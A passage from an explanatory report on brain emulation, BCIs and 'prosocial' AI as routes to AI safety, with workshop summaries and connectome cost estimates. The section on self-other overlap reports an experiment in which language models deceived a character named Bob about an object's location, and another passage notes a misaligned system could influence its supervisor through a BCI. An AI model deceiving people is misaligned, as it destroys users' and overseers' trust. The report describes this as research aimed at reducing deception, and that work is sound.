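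Koene spoke about turning a scan into a working model. He presented his practice platform and eight criteria for a successful emulation. He wanted complete worked examples, from scan data to running model, and eventually a model of one particular animal that could reproduce one of the animal's memories.

Testing methods on known circuits has two limits that matter for safety. First, an artificial circuit contains only the biology its designers put in, so a method could pass even if it ignores glia or any chemical signal they left out. Second, memory is much easier to check than character. If an animal has learned to turn left in a maze, researchers can check whether its copy does too. The safety argument depends on a copied person being as honest and kind as the original, and nobody has a comparable test for that.

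Chklovskii hoped to find the missing rules through theory. He considers existing models of neurons either too simple for emulation or needlessly detailed. His group starts from a problem a neuron might be solving, derives an algorithm that could solve it within the limits of biological hardware, and then maps the algorithm onto the cell's voltages and changing synapses. A modeller could put the resulting unit at every node of a connectome. P.K. Douglas of Neurotrust AI raised a further complication for such models, ephaptic coupling, in which the electric fields of nerve fibres directly influence their neighbours. Douglas used it to explain features of EEG, the recording of brain waves from the scalp. If ephaptic coupling also affects what the brain computes, a list of synapses would not capture it.

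### Learning from recordings, and which copy would be safer

The lo-fi group hoped to avoid most of these problems. Its seven members expected that a model trained to imitate a subject's behaviour would also learn the subject's internal organisation. Catalin Mitelut of New York University planned to try this with rodents, and Patrick Mineault of the AI institute Mila wanted to build virtual brains on which neuroscientists could experiment.

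Aurelia Song of Nectome suggested combining two sources of data. One model would learn from fMRI scans of living brains, treated as a kind of video, and another from the brain's wiring. Song pointed to weather forecasting, where large models trained on past data have done well. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because forecasters can check their models against new weather every day and nobody has a comparable stream of detailed recordings from one human brain.

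The group planned to study how a model's quality depends on how finely researchers record the brain in space and time, and to test its models with causal interventions as well as behavioural tests. For example, an experimenter could silence a group of cells in an animal and the corresponding part of the model. If both changed in the same way, the model would share at least some of the animal's internal causes, and would be closer to an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

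Participants disagreed about which kind of emulation would be safer. The hi-fi group called hi-fi emulation safer than lo-fi, though it thought a combination might be useful. The lo-fi group also presented its route as a way to safe AI. The advantages listed for it in the table were that it could be ready in time if AGI arrived sooner and that developers could modify the result with ordinary machine learning.

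For a finished copy, the hi-fi group has the better argument. A person's recordings cover only situations that person has been in, which don't include having the powers of an advanced AI, so a lo-fi model would have to extrapolate. A scan-based copy would have the person's own mechanisms for dealing with something new. That is a better starting point, but no guarantee, since no human has ever lived at a thousand times normal speed or met a thousand copies of themselves.

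The lo-fi group has the better argument about time, because a very safe technology may protect nobody if it arrives after AGI. Easy modification is a more doubtful advantage, because the retraining that developers could use to correct a fault in a lo-fi model could also let anyone who stole it remove its moral restraints.

Lo-fi models also raise a moral problem that is harder to assess. Participants listed "S-risks", meaning suffering on an enormous scale, and thought that testing for them would be less certain with lo-fi models than with hi-fi ones. A faithful copy of a person would very likely be conscious if the person was, but a model that only learned to act like the person might not be. Janis Hesse of the University of California, Berkeley, presented work on monkeys that could eventually help. Hesse's team thinks that conscious perception occurs only in waves of feedback, when the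 brain generates predictions from its model of the world. Developers who accepted this theory, which is one of several, could look for something similar in a lo-fi model.

### Making people more capable

The third working group wanted to improve existing minds rather than build a new one. Its members discussed editing embryos' genes, delivering gene therapy to adults' brains, and using brain-computer interfaces to either strengthen connections within the brain or add an "exocortex", extra computing capacity that works like more cortex. They would consider the project successful if it significantly improved people's general ability to solve problems. They argued that the people now working on alignment may not be clever enough to solve it.

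Scientists editing an embryo would have to correct its epigenome, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. The child would also have to grow up before doing any research, so embryo editing would not help against an AGI that arrives in the next decade or so. Gene therapists need a way to get large molecules into brain cells.

BCIs act on adults, and by mid-2024 more than half a dozen companies were seeking American approval for trials or sale. One of them, Synchron, had connected a trial participant's implant to OpenAI's GPT-4, so that the participant could respond to the model with brain signals. This helps people who cannot type but does not improve anyone's thinking, which would be much harder. E.J. Chichilnisky of Stanford University works on implants that restore sight by stimulating the retina's surviving cells, and he considers the existing ones ineffective. The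 retina contains many cell types, each of which sends a different signal to the brain, so an implant has to reproduce the right signal in each. Engineers cannot yet do this for the retina, so they are a long way from extending the cortex. Rao calls BCIs an "expensive, time-consuming, and high-risk pathway" for alignment.

The group itself acknowledged a larger difficulty, which is that people who are better at solving problems would also be better at building unaligned AGI. Enhancement therefore makes the world safer only if it helps alignment researchers more than it helps everybody else in AI, and implants and gene edits don't inherently do that. Participants also worried that altered brains might behave unpredictably and that enhanced people might lose their original values.

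Jan Kirchner of OpenAI questioned the hope that people could stay safe by joining themselves to AI. The title of his talk referred to weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of whether a weaker supervisor can train a more capable model to behave well. He compared the problem to one of input and output in neurotechnology, because people may be unable to take in and respond to what increasingly complex AI systems produce. He said uploading or a BCI might help, but strongly cautioned that people connected directly to an AI could still be at risk.

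The caution seems right. A faster connection lets a person receive more of what an AI produces, but the person must still judge it with the same brain. If a system writes a plan its supervisor can't understand, delivering it in a second instead of an hour changes little. A connection that also writes to the brain could give a misaligned system a new way to influence the person supposed to check it. These problems weaken the case for BCIs as protection in themselves, but are less serious for the narrower proposal, among the ideas of January 2023, of using BCIs to collect data about what people value.

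Kirchner also distinguished the technical problem of aligning an AI to a target from the philosophical problem of choosing the target, and wanted people to decide deliberately which parts of human life to preserve. Copying a brain still involves that choice, because somebody has to pick whose brain to copy.

### Building empathy into AI

Supporters of the prosocial route want to build what neuroscientists have learned about empathy and cooperation into ordinary AI systems, which requires no scan or implant. Diogo de Lucena of AE Studio, a software company that helped sponsor the workshop, presented work based on the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory. According to this theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and uses the same machinery to follow the attention of others.

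Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, give the details. De Lucena and Graziano were among them. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, to classify pictures of objects and to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Some networks had a second task, to predict the activity of their own inner neurons. Training minimised a combined error:

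L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n)(â − a)²

Here L_c is the error on the main task, a is the actual activity of n chosen neurons, and â is the network's prediction of that activity. The weights w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks. The network can reduce the second term by predicting better, but also by changing the activity to make itself easier to predict.

The networks did become simpler by both measures that Premakumar and colleagues used. The connection strengths in the final layer clustered more closely around small values, and the estimated number of parameters the networks effectively used fell. Accuracy mostly stayed about the same, although the smallest networks trained on digits stopped learning their main task when the self-prediction task had too much weight.

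At the workshop, de Lucena then suggested that simpler agents would be easier for other agents to understand and might therefore cooperate better. The experiment did not test this, because each network worked alone. Being easy to understand also has little to do with kindness. A chess program that always plays the same opening is easy to predict but has no concern for its opponent. Predictability would be useful to someone supervising an AI, but the experiment falls well short of showing a route to AI that cares about people.

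The prosocial working group wanted to combine these self-modelling agents with "homeostatic" ones, which must keep an internal quantity, such as energy, within safe limits. The group reasoned that an agent that can come to harm could learn what harm means to others. It planned a benchmark for empathy across many situations and aimed to produce agents with a strong aversion to harming people. It also expected a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance developers give up to make a system safe, so a negative one would mean that safer systems also worked better.

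A later experiment supports both the plan and the warning about empathy in the participants' table. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, put homeostatic agents together in three simple simulated environments. Agents helped a partner only when their own internal state was coupled to the partner's, so that its distress lowered their own well-being. Being able to observe the partner's state was not enough to make them help.

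This route would still have to solve two problems. Yoshida and Man designed the coupling into the agents, in effect specifying that they should care. The agents could learn to infer a partner's state from its outward expressions of emotion, but they did so by referring to their own, which assumes that both have similar bodies, as an AI system and a human do not.

AE Studio tried a related idea on language models. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, gave each model a story in which it wants to steal an expensive object and a burglar called Bob asks which of two rooms the object is in. Sending Bob to the wrong room counted as deception. They then trained each model to make its internal activity more alike on pairs of prompts, one about recommending a room to oneself and one about recommending it to Bob.

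Before training, the smallest of the three models deceived Bob 73.6% of the time and the two larger ones always did. Asking them to be honest made almost no difference. Training reduced the rates to 17.3% for the smallest, 9.4% for the middle one and 2.7% for the largest. In a new story about a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob altogether, but the smallest still did so almost every time.

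These are large effects, and the method takes few resources. But a model that had confused Bob with itself would also name the right room, since it would answer Bob as it would answer itself. Carauleanu and colleagues checked for this by asking where Bob believed an object to be when he and the model had seen it in different places. The models answered correctly at least 95% of the time, so they could evidently still tell Bob from themselves. These stories cannot show whether the effect would survive in a capable agent with a long task and a real reason to deceive.

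### Value drift

Rao groups Avramidou's talk with the prosocial approaches, but it matters most to emulation. Avramidou used evolutionary theory to ask what would happen to an emulation's initial human values. Some emulations would leave more copies than others, and she asked which entities selection would act on, which would benefit in the long run and which would have to adapt.

Selection can change the values of a population even if no individual ever changes. Suppose that 1% of emulations have a trait, such as indifference to leisure, that lets them make 10% more copies than the others in each round of copying. After t rounds, the ratio of those with the trait to those without it is

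(1/99) × 1.1^t

They are in the majority after 49 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day. Individual emulations may also change their minds as they have new experiences, which adds a second kind of drift.

Carl Shulman had described where this might lead more than a decade earlier, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Like Hanson, he expected subsistence wages, at which even slightly less productive lineages could no longer afford the hardware. The most productive emulations would be those willing to die for the job, because an employer could save one at its freshest, run a copy for an hour, delete it and start another. Selection would favour groups of copies that accepted this for the good of the group, and could leave a population with "quite inhuman values".

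The same trick offers a defence. If each copy works only briefly before being replaced by a fresh one from the same saved state, its values have no time to drift. This requires deleting enormous numbers of emulations, each of which might be a person. Shulman also noted that a government staffed this way could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

Hanson replied on his blog, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that the method would also hold back innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things and may be hard to merge again. He thought contracts and property rights would give emulations most of the benefits of cooperation without identical values. This is a reason to doubt that one giant group of copies would take over, but it doesn't resolve the concern about drift, since Hanson also expected the values of separate lineages to diverge as they adapted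 to local circumstances.

His point about learning matters for safety because the most popular proposed use for emulations is alignment research, and a researcher who forgot everything after an hour would make little progress. The project could save a new state each time the researcher learned something important, but each new state would also include any other changes, and somebody would have to check it.

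Avramidou was still fairly hopeful. She argued that drift depends on the environment, which people can shape so that emulations do best by cooperating with humans, who also benefit. This is plausible for a small project that controls its own computers and decides who gets copied. It is much less plausible once rival companies or countries have emulations, because whoever drops the restrictions gains an advantage. Value drift is therefore a limited objection to having a few emulated researchers work on alignment for a short time, but a serious one to the idea that a large population of emulations could compete with AGI indefinitely and keep human values, which the participants' table lists among the benefits.

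### Perceived barriers and the unfinished roadmap

The organisers also asked participants to name the top barrier to emulation research. Apart from "other", the answers were a lack of funding, a lack of expert knowledge in neuroscience, a lack of paradigms or start-ups to guide research, a lack of interest because AI safety offers so many other things to work on, and a lack of interest from the wider AI safety community. The scale on the chart of answers ends at 12, so probably no more than a dozen of the sixty people present gave even the most common answer.

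These are mostly complaints about support, as at Oxford, and they come from people who already thought the subject worth a two-day workshop. An outsider might say that AI safety researchers show little interest because emulation looks too slow. In his talk, "Naysayers Are Your Unpaid Focus Group", Sandberg took such criticism more seriously. He listed the usual objections, including ethical concerns, technical limits and the lack of a clear definition of success, and wanted the field to use them to improve its plans, for instance by agreeing on benchmarks.

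A clear definition of success was also a priority for the group writing the new roadmap. The group had hoped to publish it at this workshop, but in May 2024 had only an outline and a division of labour. Two people would lead the work to make sure it was finished, with regular editorial meetings and several rounds of review. The roadmap would open with an introduction, followed by chapters on criteria for success, validation, and the main approaches and their timelines, then long appendices on topics ranging from scanning to AI safety. The group thought that employing someone to oversee the project might help.

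Its members worried that, in a field this speculative, an influential roadmap could commit people to one approach before they knew which was best, so they wanted to keep revising it. The programme for the following year's workshop (Foresight Institute, 2025) includes a talk called "Implementing the WBE Roadmap".

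## The costs and dates estimated in 2024

The Berkeley participants also estimated what each route would cost and how long it would take. Each group worked out its own figures, and the groups then combined them into one comparison. Rao calls the results "ballpark estimates", meant only for comparing the routes, and notes that the participants did not all agree on the timelines or details.

| Route | Cost | Time |
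|---|---|---|
| Hi-fi emulation of a human | $2–4 billion | About 10 years of development, then about 5 of construction |
| Lo-fi emulation of a mouse | $20 million or more | 4 years |
| Lo-fi emulation of a macaque | $100 million | 5–6 years |
| Lo-fi emulation of a human | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| Germline editing (of embryos) | $10–100 million | Under 5 years |
| Gene editing in living people | Over $100 million | About 5–8 years |
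| Brain-computer interfaces | Over $1 billion | Over 5 years |
| Prosocial AI | $1 million | 3 years |

The time estimates have different endpoints. The estimate for embryo editing ends with the birth of a baby, while the one for gene editing in living people ends when the technique becomes feasible, not when doctors could offer it. For prosocial AI, the $1 million would pay for a first version that combined the homeostatic and self-modelling agents, but the three years include scaling the method to larger models, which would presumably cost much more.

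The participants gave only lower limits for BCIs, including "over 5 years". Juan Benet of Protocol Labs, which helped sponsor the workshop, forecast in a talk that transformative BCIs would emerge within thirty years. His forecast is compatible with the participants' estimate, so that estimate rules out very little.

The $2–4 billion for hi-fi emulation covers a human connectome, data on how the neurons function and an efficient way of running the model. This is twenty to forty times McIntyre's limit for the scan alone. Rao gives no breakdown, and it is unclear whether the sum includes the ten years of development. The participants also noted that building a custom X-ray facility might cost only $10–20 million, which does not include the cost of using it to map a brain.

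### Conflicting figures

Several of the estimates exist in more than one version. Rao's headline figure for hi-fi emulation is ten years, but this omits the five years of construction. With construction included, a project begun in 2024 would produce the first emulation in 2039, not 2034. The hi-fi group, for which Rao lists only three members, estimated in its own presentation that mouse data would take two to five years and human data five to fifteen. Those estimates don't include the time needed to turn the data into a working model.

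The lo-fi figures differ more. Modelling a mouse costs at least $20 million in the table but $5–10 million in the group's presentation, which is closer to the Oxford group's guess of $10 million a year earlier. Modelling a human takes seven years in the table and up to twenty in the presentation. These times might be compatible if the table's are for separate stages, since modelling a mouse, then a macaque and then a human would take sixteen or seventeen years in all. The group may also have had a more complete model in mind, since its twenty years were for "comprehensive" human modelling. It is unclear from Rao's account which explanation is right, and the difference would matter to a funder concerned about AGI in the 2030s.

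The table also weakens one of the main arguments for lo-fi emulation, that it should be much cheaper. For a human, it would save at most three quarters of the hi-fi cost, and it could save nothing, depending on where the costs fall within the estimated ranges. Its main advantage in the table is speed, since it would take seven years rather than fifteen.

Rao does not explain how the participants arrived at $1–2 billion for a lo-fi human. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the operating cost of an fMRI scanner as about $1,000 an hour, so $1 billion would pay for a million hours of scanning. Mineault said at the workshop that a million hours of neural data would correspond to about a trillion tokens, the units of text from which language models learn, and thought this might be close to the right amount for training. But a million hours is 114 years of continuous scanning, so the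 recordings would have to come from many people, and the result would be a model of people in general rather than a copy of any one person.

### The price of a neuron

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so $2–4 billion for the whole project would be 2 to 5 cents per neuron. The hi-fi group estimated $30–400 million for a mouse connectome. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so that would be roughly $0.40 to $6 per neuron.

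The human figure is therefore based on a cost per neuron between 9 and 250 times lower than in the mouse project. It also covers more work, because the mouse figure includes only the wiring. At the mouse price per neuron, a human connectome would cost between $37 billion and $490 billion.

Some of the saving could come from scale. A human project could reuse methods and software that the mouse project had paid for, and microscope makers might charge less for a very large order. But each human neuron needs more imaging than a mouse neuron. The brain volumes that Collins and colleagues used imply that a human brain has about twice as much tissue per neuron as a mouse brain.

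Even the mouse figure was optimistic by the standards of the time. *Scaling up connectomics*, published in 2023 by the British research charity Wellcome, considered what it would take to map a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. It drew on the literature and leading researchers' opinions, and recommended a mouse connectome as a goal for the next ten to fifteen years. Max Schons, who led the work on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, gives Wellcome's costs for imaging and proofreading in an essay. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, who also spoke at Berkeley, gives them too, and his *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024) adds the cost of the software stage between imaging and proofreading.

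| Stage | Cost for one mouse brain | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | About 5 years |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons by software | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading by people | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), adds that the imaging would require twenty microscopes running continuously and produce about 500 petabytes of data. The whole job could take up to 17 years. Proofreading alone costs $100 to $300 per neuron. Even at $100, proofreading every neuron in a mouse brain would cost about 18 times the Berkeley group's highest estimate for the entire mouse connectome.

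### Why proofreading cost so much

Proofreading means checking and correcting the software's tracing of each neuron. The software makes two kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, leaving a length of axon and all its synapses unattached to any known cell. A merge error joins two neurons into one, and a model built from the map would send signals to cells that the real neuron never reached. Proofreaders go through the images, reattach the fragments and separate the wrongly joined cells.

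Even very accurate software leaves a great deal of this work, because axons are so long compared with the thickness of an image. At 20 nanometres per image, one millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 images. Suppose the software loses the thread, on average, only once in 50,000 images. The chance that it follows the whole millimetre correctly is

(1 − 1/50,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.37

and many axons are much longer than a millimetre. One mistake near the cell body can cut off everything beyond it. Missing or damaged slices make mistakes more likely.

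Scientists from more than 76 laboratories and volunteers from the public spent an estimated 33 person-years proofreading the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. The brain has about 140,000 neurons, so at 2,000 working hours a year, proofreading took an average of about 28 minutes per neuron.

Mouse neurons are bigger and have more complicated branches. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that one pyramidal neuron from the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours to proofread, counting only the nearby part of its axon. At $10 an hour for outsourced proofreaders, the labour costs $400, and a laboratory that hires a reconstruction service may pay $500 to $1,000. Pyramidal neurons are among the hardest cells to trace, so the average per neuron over a whole brain should be lower.

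Because of this cost, the largest maps of mammalian brains remain mostly uncorrected. Proofreaders had finished about 1,700 of the roughly 100,000 neurons in MICrONS, a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, when the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* appeared. They had finished about 100 of 16,000 in the human sample that Berger described at Berkeley.

Wellcome estimates that proofreading a whole mouse brain with existing technology might take about 100,000 person-years. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) cites the same study for a figure of 300,000 to 1 million. The dollar range could fit either estimate. At 100,000 person-years, it implies $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, which would suit professional staff. At the larger figures, it implies a little over $20,000, close to a year's earnings at $10 an hour. Either way, proofreading costs far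 more than everything else combined. Payne puts its share at over 95%, which is about right for the high end of the range in the table, but at the low end the share is nearer 86%.

### What would have to become cheaper

Mineault and colleagues scaled up the Wellcome estimate by brain volume and got between $20 trillion and $59 trillion for a human connectome by electron microscopy. The higher figure is about two years of American economic output. To reach the workshop's $2–4 billion, the cost would have to fall by a factor of between 5,000 and 30,000. Niccolò Zanichelli, who contributed to the paper, had been in the three-person hi-fi group six months earlier, so the group was presumably counting on a different technology.

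Human proofreading would have to disappear almost completely. At $10 an hour, 2 to 5 cents would pay for 8 to 17 seconds of a person's time, even if imaging, computing and everything else were free.

Software already does some of the proofreading. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on people's corrections to a map of a male fruit fly's nervous system. They calculated that it would provide 90% of the benefit of one proofreading procedure at a fifth of the cost. The model also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a proofreader four years, but this raised the share of connections in the finished map by only 1.3 percentage points.

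Google Research's PATHFINDER system brought a larger gain, letting proofreaders work 84 times as fast in tests on high-quality images. If the same gain applied to a mouse pyramidal neuron, the 40 hours would fall to about half an hour and the $400 to just under $5. At that price, proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost about $330 million, which fits within the Berkeley group's range but uses up most of it. Proofreading a human brain would cost about $400 billion. To stay within $2–4 billion, people could check at most about one neuron in a hundred, and the software would have to get the rest right by itself.

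E11 Bio is developing barcoding, which might remove the need for most of the checking. Scientists give neurons genes for a set of small protein tags, and each neuron makes its own random combination of them. Fluorescent antibodies then show which tags a piece of tissue contains. If the software loses track of an axon at a damaged slice, it can look for the same combination on the other side. With 18 tags there are 2^18, or 262,144, combinations, and each further tag doubles the number. With 27 tags there would be more combinations than neurons in a mouse brain, and with 37 there would be more than in a human brain. Some neurons would still get the same combination by chance, but their positions would usually distinguish them.

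Payne expected barcoding, cheaper microscopes and more efficient software to cut the total cost a hundredfold, and predicted a mouse connectome within five years. A hundredth of the Wellcome total is between about $80 million and $220 million, well inside the Berkeley group's range for a mouse. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a proposal from the American think tank IFP, put the near-future cost of a mouse connectome nearer to $30 million, the same as the Berkeley group's lowest figure. The Berkeley group had described barcodes and expansion microscopy as promising, so it was probably counting on the same improvements as Payne. But Payne's hundredfold reduction is a developer's target for a method that had so far mapped only part of a mouse's hippocampus. Even with that reduction, mapping a human brain would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

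Barcoding also poses a difficulty beyond the number of neurons. Only living cells can make the proteins, so a person would have to receive the genes before death. Viruses are the usual carriers, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes one that reaches 5–20% of the brain's cells when injected into the blood. A barcode-based map would need the genes to reach nearly all of them.

If barcodes did work, much of the expense would move from proofreading to imaging. The calculations of Collins and colleagues imply that scanning a human brain in the five years allowed for construction would take about $33 billion worth of the fastest electron microscopes, or $680 million worth of light-sheet microscopes with expanded tissue. Only the light-sheet figure fits the budget, and it is a best case, because reading barcodes requires imaging the same tissue repeatedly. Mineault and colleagues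 cite an estimate of $7 million for a mouse connectome, after an initial outlay of $10 million, which assumes about 100 images of every point. If each image took as long as the first, a human brain would need $68 billion worth of light-sheet microscopes.

Mineault and colleagues suggested that microscopes with five lasers and five cameras could read the barcodes in three rounds. By the same rough arithmetic, the microscopes would then cost about $2 billion, excluding the extra equipment. They concluded that a human connectome could be feasible in less than ten years for less than $1 billion, provided that barcodes eliminated proofreading and that software and storage kept up. Storage looks like the easiest condition to meet, because the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a compression method that shrinks such images 128-fold without harming the reconstruction. That would cut the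 $2.3 billion that Collins and colleagues calculated for hard disks to about $18 million, although repeated imaging would raise the figure.

The workshop's estimate also has to cover translation, and nobody knows what that will cost. The hi-fi group wanted recordings of neurons' activity paired with scans of the same neurons, so that a neural network could learn to predict activity from structure. Schons describes a larval zebrafish project in which scientists recorded about 70,000 neurons and then scanned the same animal's brain. It had cost more than $10 million since 2019, or over $140 per neuron, and the proofreading was still unfinished. A human project could afford paired data for only a tiny sample of neurons and would have to infer the behaviour of the rest from their structure. Schons calls that approach speculative and thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could help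 show how much data it needs.

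## The San Francisco workshop of 2025 and AI trained on brain data

Foresight held its third emulation workshop in San Francisco on 11 and 12 October 2025, according to Foresight Institute's *Workshops*. The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Foresight put recordings of some talks and project pitches online, but published no written report like those on the Oxford and Berkeley workshops. As a result, there is no public table of costs and dates to compare with the 2024 estimates.

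Working groups again ended the meeting by pitching projects. There seem to have been far more groups than at Berkeley, since Foresight Institute's *State Tracking and Hacking* (2025) is the pitch of Group 22. Another pitch, Foresight Institute's *Organizing Committee for Brain Mapping* (2025), has a title that recalls the complaint at Oxford that emulation needed a large organisation with a common plan.

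### From copying brains to connecting them

Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* (2025) lists more than eighty presenters and participants. Many came from companies developing brain-computer interfaces, including Neuralink, Synchron, Paradromics and Merge Labs. Viren Jain came from Google Research, Matthew Botvinick from the AI developer Anthropic, and Jacques Carolan from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research for the British government. Payne, Mineault, Collins, Huffman and Andregg had also taken part in earlier workshops. Neither Koene nor Sandberg, who had co-chaired both, is listed.

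The stated purpose had changed too. The Foresight Institute began its 2024 invitation by presenting emulation as a source of "human-aligned software intelligence". It began the 2025 invitation with the medical and scientific benefits of neurotechnology, then said the technology might provide "tools for humans to better collaborate or compete with AI systems" or insights into building more human-like AGI. Companies can share this aim much more easily, because an implant that helps its user work with an AI system meets it whether or not the implant makes any AI safer.

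Foresight went further in this direction with a workshop in San Francisco from 28 to 30 September 2026. Its *AI for Frontier & Meta Science* describes three strands. One combined emulation, BCIs and brain-inspired AI, and the other two were longevity and nanotechnology, and the infrastructure of science. Foresight does not call the workshop a sequel to the 2025 meeting, but its *Neurotechnology* presents it as the field's workshop. Tom Oxley of Synchron and Mikhail Shapiro of Merge Labs, who attended in 2025, are also among the 2026 speakers and contributors. The description asks participants to build scientific tools "with risks in mind", but it does not mention emulation as a defence against AGI.

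### Brain mapping and the next five years

A good deal of the 2025 programme covered brain mapping. The recorded talks included *What's Possible in Brain Circuit Mapping in 5 Years* (Payne, 2025) and talks by Ed Boyden of MIT and Bobby Kasthuri of the University of Chicago. All three speakers were working on methods that could change the estimates made at Berkeley.

Payne's company, E11 Bio, had released the details of its barcoding method, PRISM, ten days before the workshop. In *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) tested it on a piece of mouse hippocampus. They injected a living mouse with harmless viruses carrying the genes for 18 tags, and several viruses infected each neuron at random.

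The team then sliced the tissue and swelled it to five times its original width, which let them resolve details of about 35 × 35 × 80 nanometres. A microscope can distinguish only a few colours at once, so they stained the tissue with antibodies for up to six targets, imaged it, washed the antibodies out and repeated the process. Seven rounds covered the 18 tags and five proteins found at synapses. The team stained the same tag in every round so they could align the images.

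Software first combined the barcodes with the shapes in the images to decide where one neuron ended and the next began. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, report that this let the software follow a neuron four times as far before making a mistake as it could with a single colour. The software then compared the average barcodes of nearby fragments and joined those that matched, across gaps of up to hundreds of microns. This doubled the distance, for an eightfold gain overall.

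The number of possible barcodes exaggerates how well they separate neurons, because each tag appeared in only about 20% of the cells. If the tags were independent of one another, two neurons would agree on any one tag with a probability of 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and on all of them with a probability of

0.68^18 ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. If each tag appeared in half the cells, the probability would be one in 262,144. At the 20% rate, it would take 47 tags to push the chance of a match below one in 70 million, roughly the number of neurons in a mouse brain. Simply counting combinations suggests that 27 would do. PRISM can tolerate many matches because the software compares only fragments that lie close together, but some of its wrongly joined neurons did come from shared barcodes.

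The pilot also covered only a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, about 1/50,000 of a mouse brain. The eightfold gain is over single-colour light microscopy, not electron microscopy, and it applies only to the neurons that took up the viruses. Park and colleagues call the labelling sparse, whereas a connectome must include every neuron.

An eightfold gain would still leave a great deal of proofreading. According to Park and colleagues, people made more than a million corrections to finish about 1,500 cells in the largest connected part of a cubic-millimetre map of mouse brain, or almost 700 per cell. If barcodes reduced this by a factor of eight, a whole mouse brain would still need about six billion corrections. The comparison is rough, because the two projects used different kinds of image, but the pilot fell far short of the hundredfold saving that Payne had forecast. Payne and colleagues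 suggest adding software that checks whether a neuron's overall shape makes sense, as Google's PATHFINDER does, and the gains from barcodes and software might multiply.

Kasthuri is developing NeuroPEEM to speed up imaging. A scanning electron microscope builds up an image point by point, whereas NeuroPEEM shines light on a slice of tissue so that it gives off electrons, and captures a whole area at once. In *Mapping the Brain's Wiring Diagram at Industrial Scale*, Kasthuri says the method is more than 300 times faster and cheaper than existing ones. If that holds against the fastest electron microscopes, and the instruments cost the same, the 1,667 years that Collins and colleagues calculated for a human brain would fall to less than six. Kasthuri also runs Meridian Neuro, the start-up selling the technology, so an independent comparison would be welcome. Faster imaging would not reduce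 tracing errors, which accounted for most of the cost in the Wellcome estimate.

Jain's team at Google helped develop a third method, LICONN, with the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. Foresight Institute's *Viren Jain* describes it as the first verified method for mapping connections with light microscopes. LICONN stains protein throughout the tissue, so unlike PRISM it shows cells that no virus has reached. But it doesn't give cells barcodes, so the software has to follow each neuron through unbroken tissue, and a missing slice can make the tracing fail.

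Together, these methods make it more plausible than it was in 2023 that a mouse connectome could be completed within several years. They help much less with a human connectome, partly because barcoding needs a living brain. A finished map also wouldn't show how the neurons behave. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Kording (2025) argue for applying new tools to an entire small brain, starting with *C. elegans*, to learn how molecules produce the activity of neurons and how neurons together produce behaviour. Biologists have had the worm's wiring for decades, so it would be a cheap test of whether anyone can work out how neurons behave from a map of their connections.

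### How to train a model on brain activity

Other speakers at the San Francisco workshop wanted to learn the brain's behaviour directly from recordings, which is the basis of the lo-fi route. They followed the example of foundation models, which are large networks, such as language models, that developers train on a lot of data and then adapt to many tasks. Azabou (2025) spoke about foundation models trained on neural recordings in *Towards Foundation Models of the Brain*.

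The first step is to record brain activity. Electrodes can detect the spikes of single neurons, and calcium imaging films neurons that light up when active. Both usually require opening the skull. Functional MRI and EEG do not, but each measurement combines the activity of many thousands of cells.

Next, developers clean the data and cut it into tokens. A token might be one spike, the number of spikes in a fiftieth of a second, or a short stretch of an EEG trace. They also have to align recordings from different brains, because the twelfth neuron on one mouse's electrode has no counterpart on another's. One solution is to learn a separate translation from each animal's recordings into a common set of patterns, then train a shared network on those patterns.

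The network then learns to predict what comes next. If x_t is the brain's recorded activity at moment t, training adjusts the network to make this sum as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

Here p is the probability that the network gave to what happened next. A confident wrong guess adds a lot to the sum, and a confident right one adds almost nothing. To generate new activity, developers have the network predict one step, feed that prediction back in as if it were real, and repeat.

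In *Scaling Next-Brain-Token Prediction*, Csaky, whose research Foresight funds, prompts a model with a snippet of real brain activity. The model has to infer from the snippet whose brain activity it is continuing and what that person is doing. Csaky argues that a good test must check whether the output stays realistic over time and whether it depends on the prompt. Otherwise, a model could score well by producing plausible activity that isn't specific to any person, which would be a serious failure in a technology meant to preserve a person's values.

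A brain also acts on the world and senses the result, which a model of brain activity alone leaves out. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault and colleagues therefore describe an "embodied digital twin", a model of brain activity that controls a simulated body in a simulated environment. They cite a virtual rat as an early example. Its developers trained an artificial neural network to move the simulated body as real rats move, and activity inside the network came to resemble activity in the rats' control circuits.

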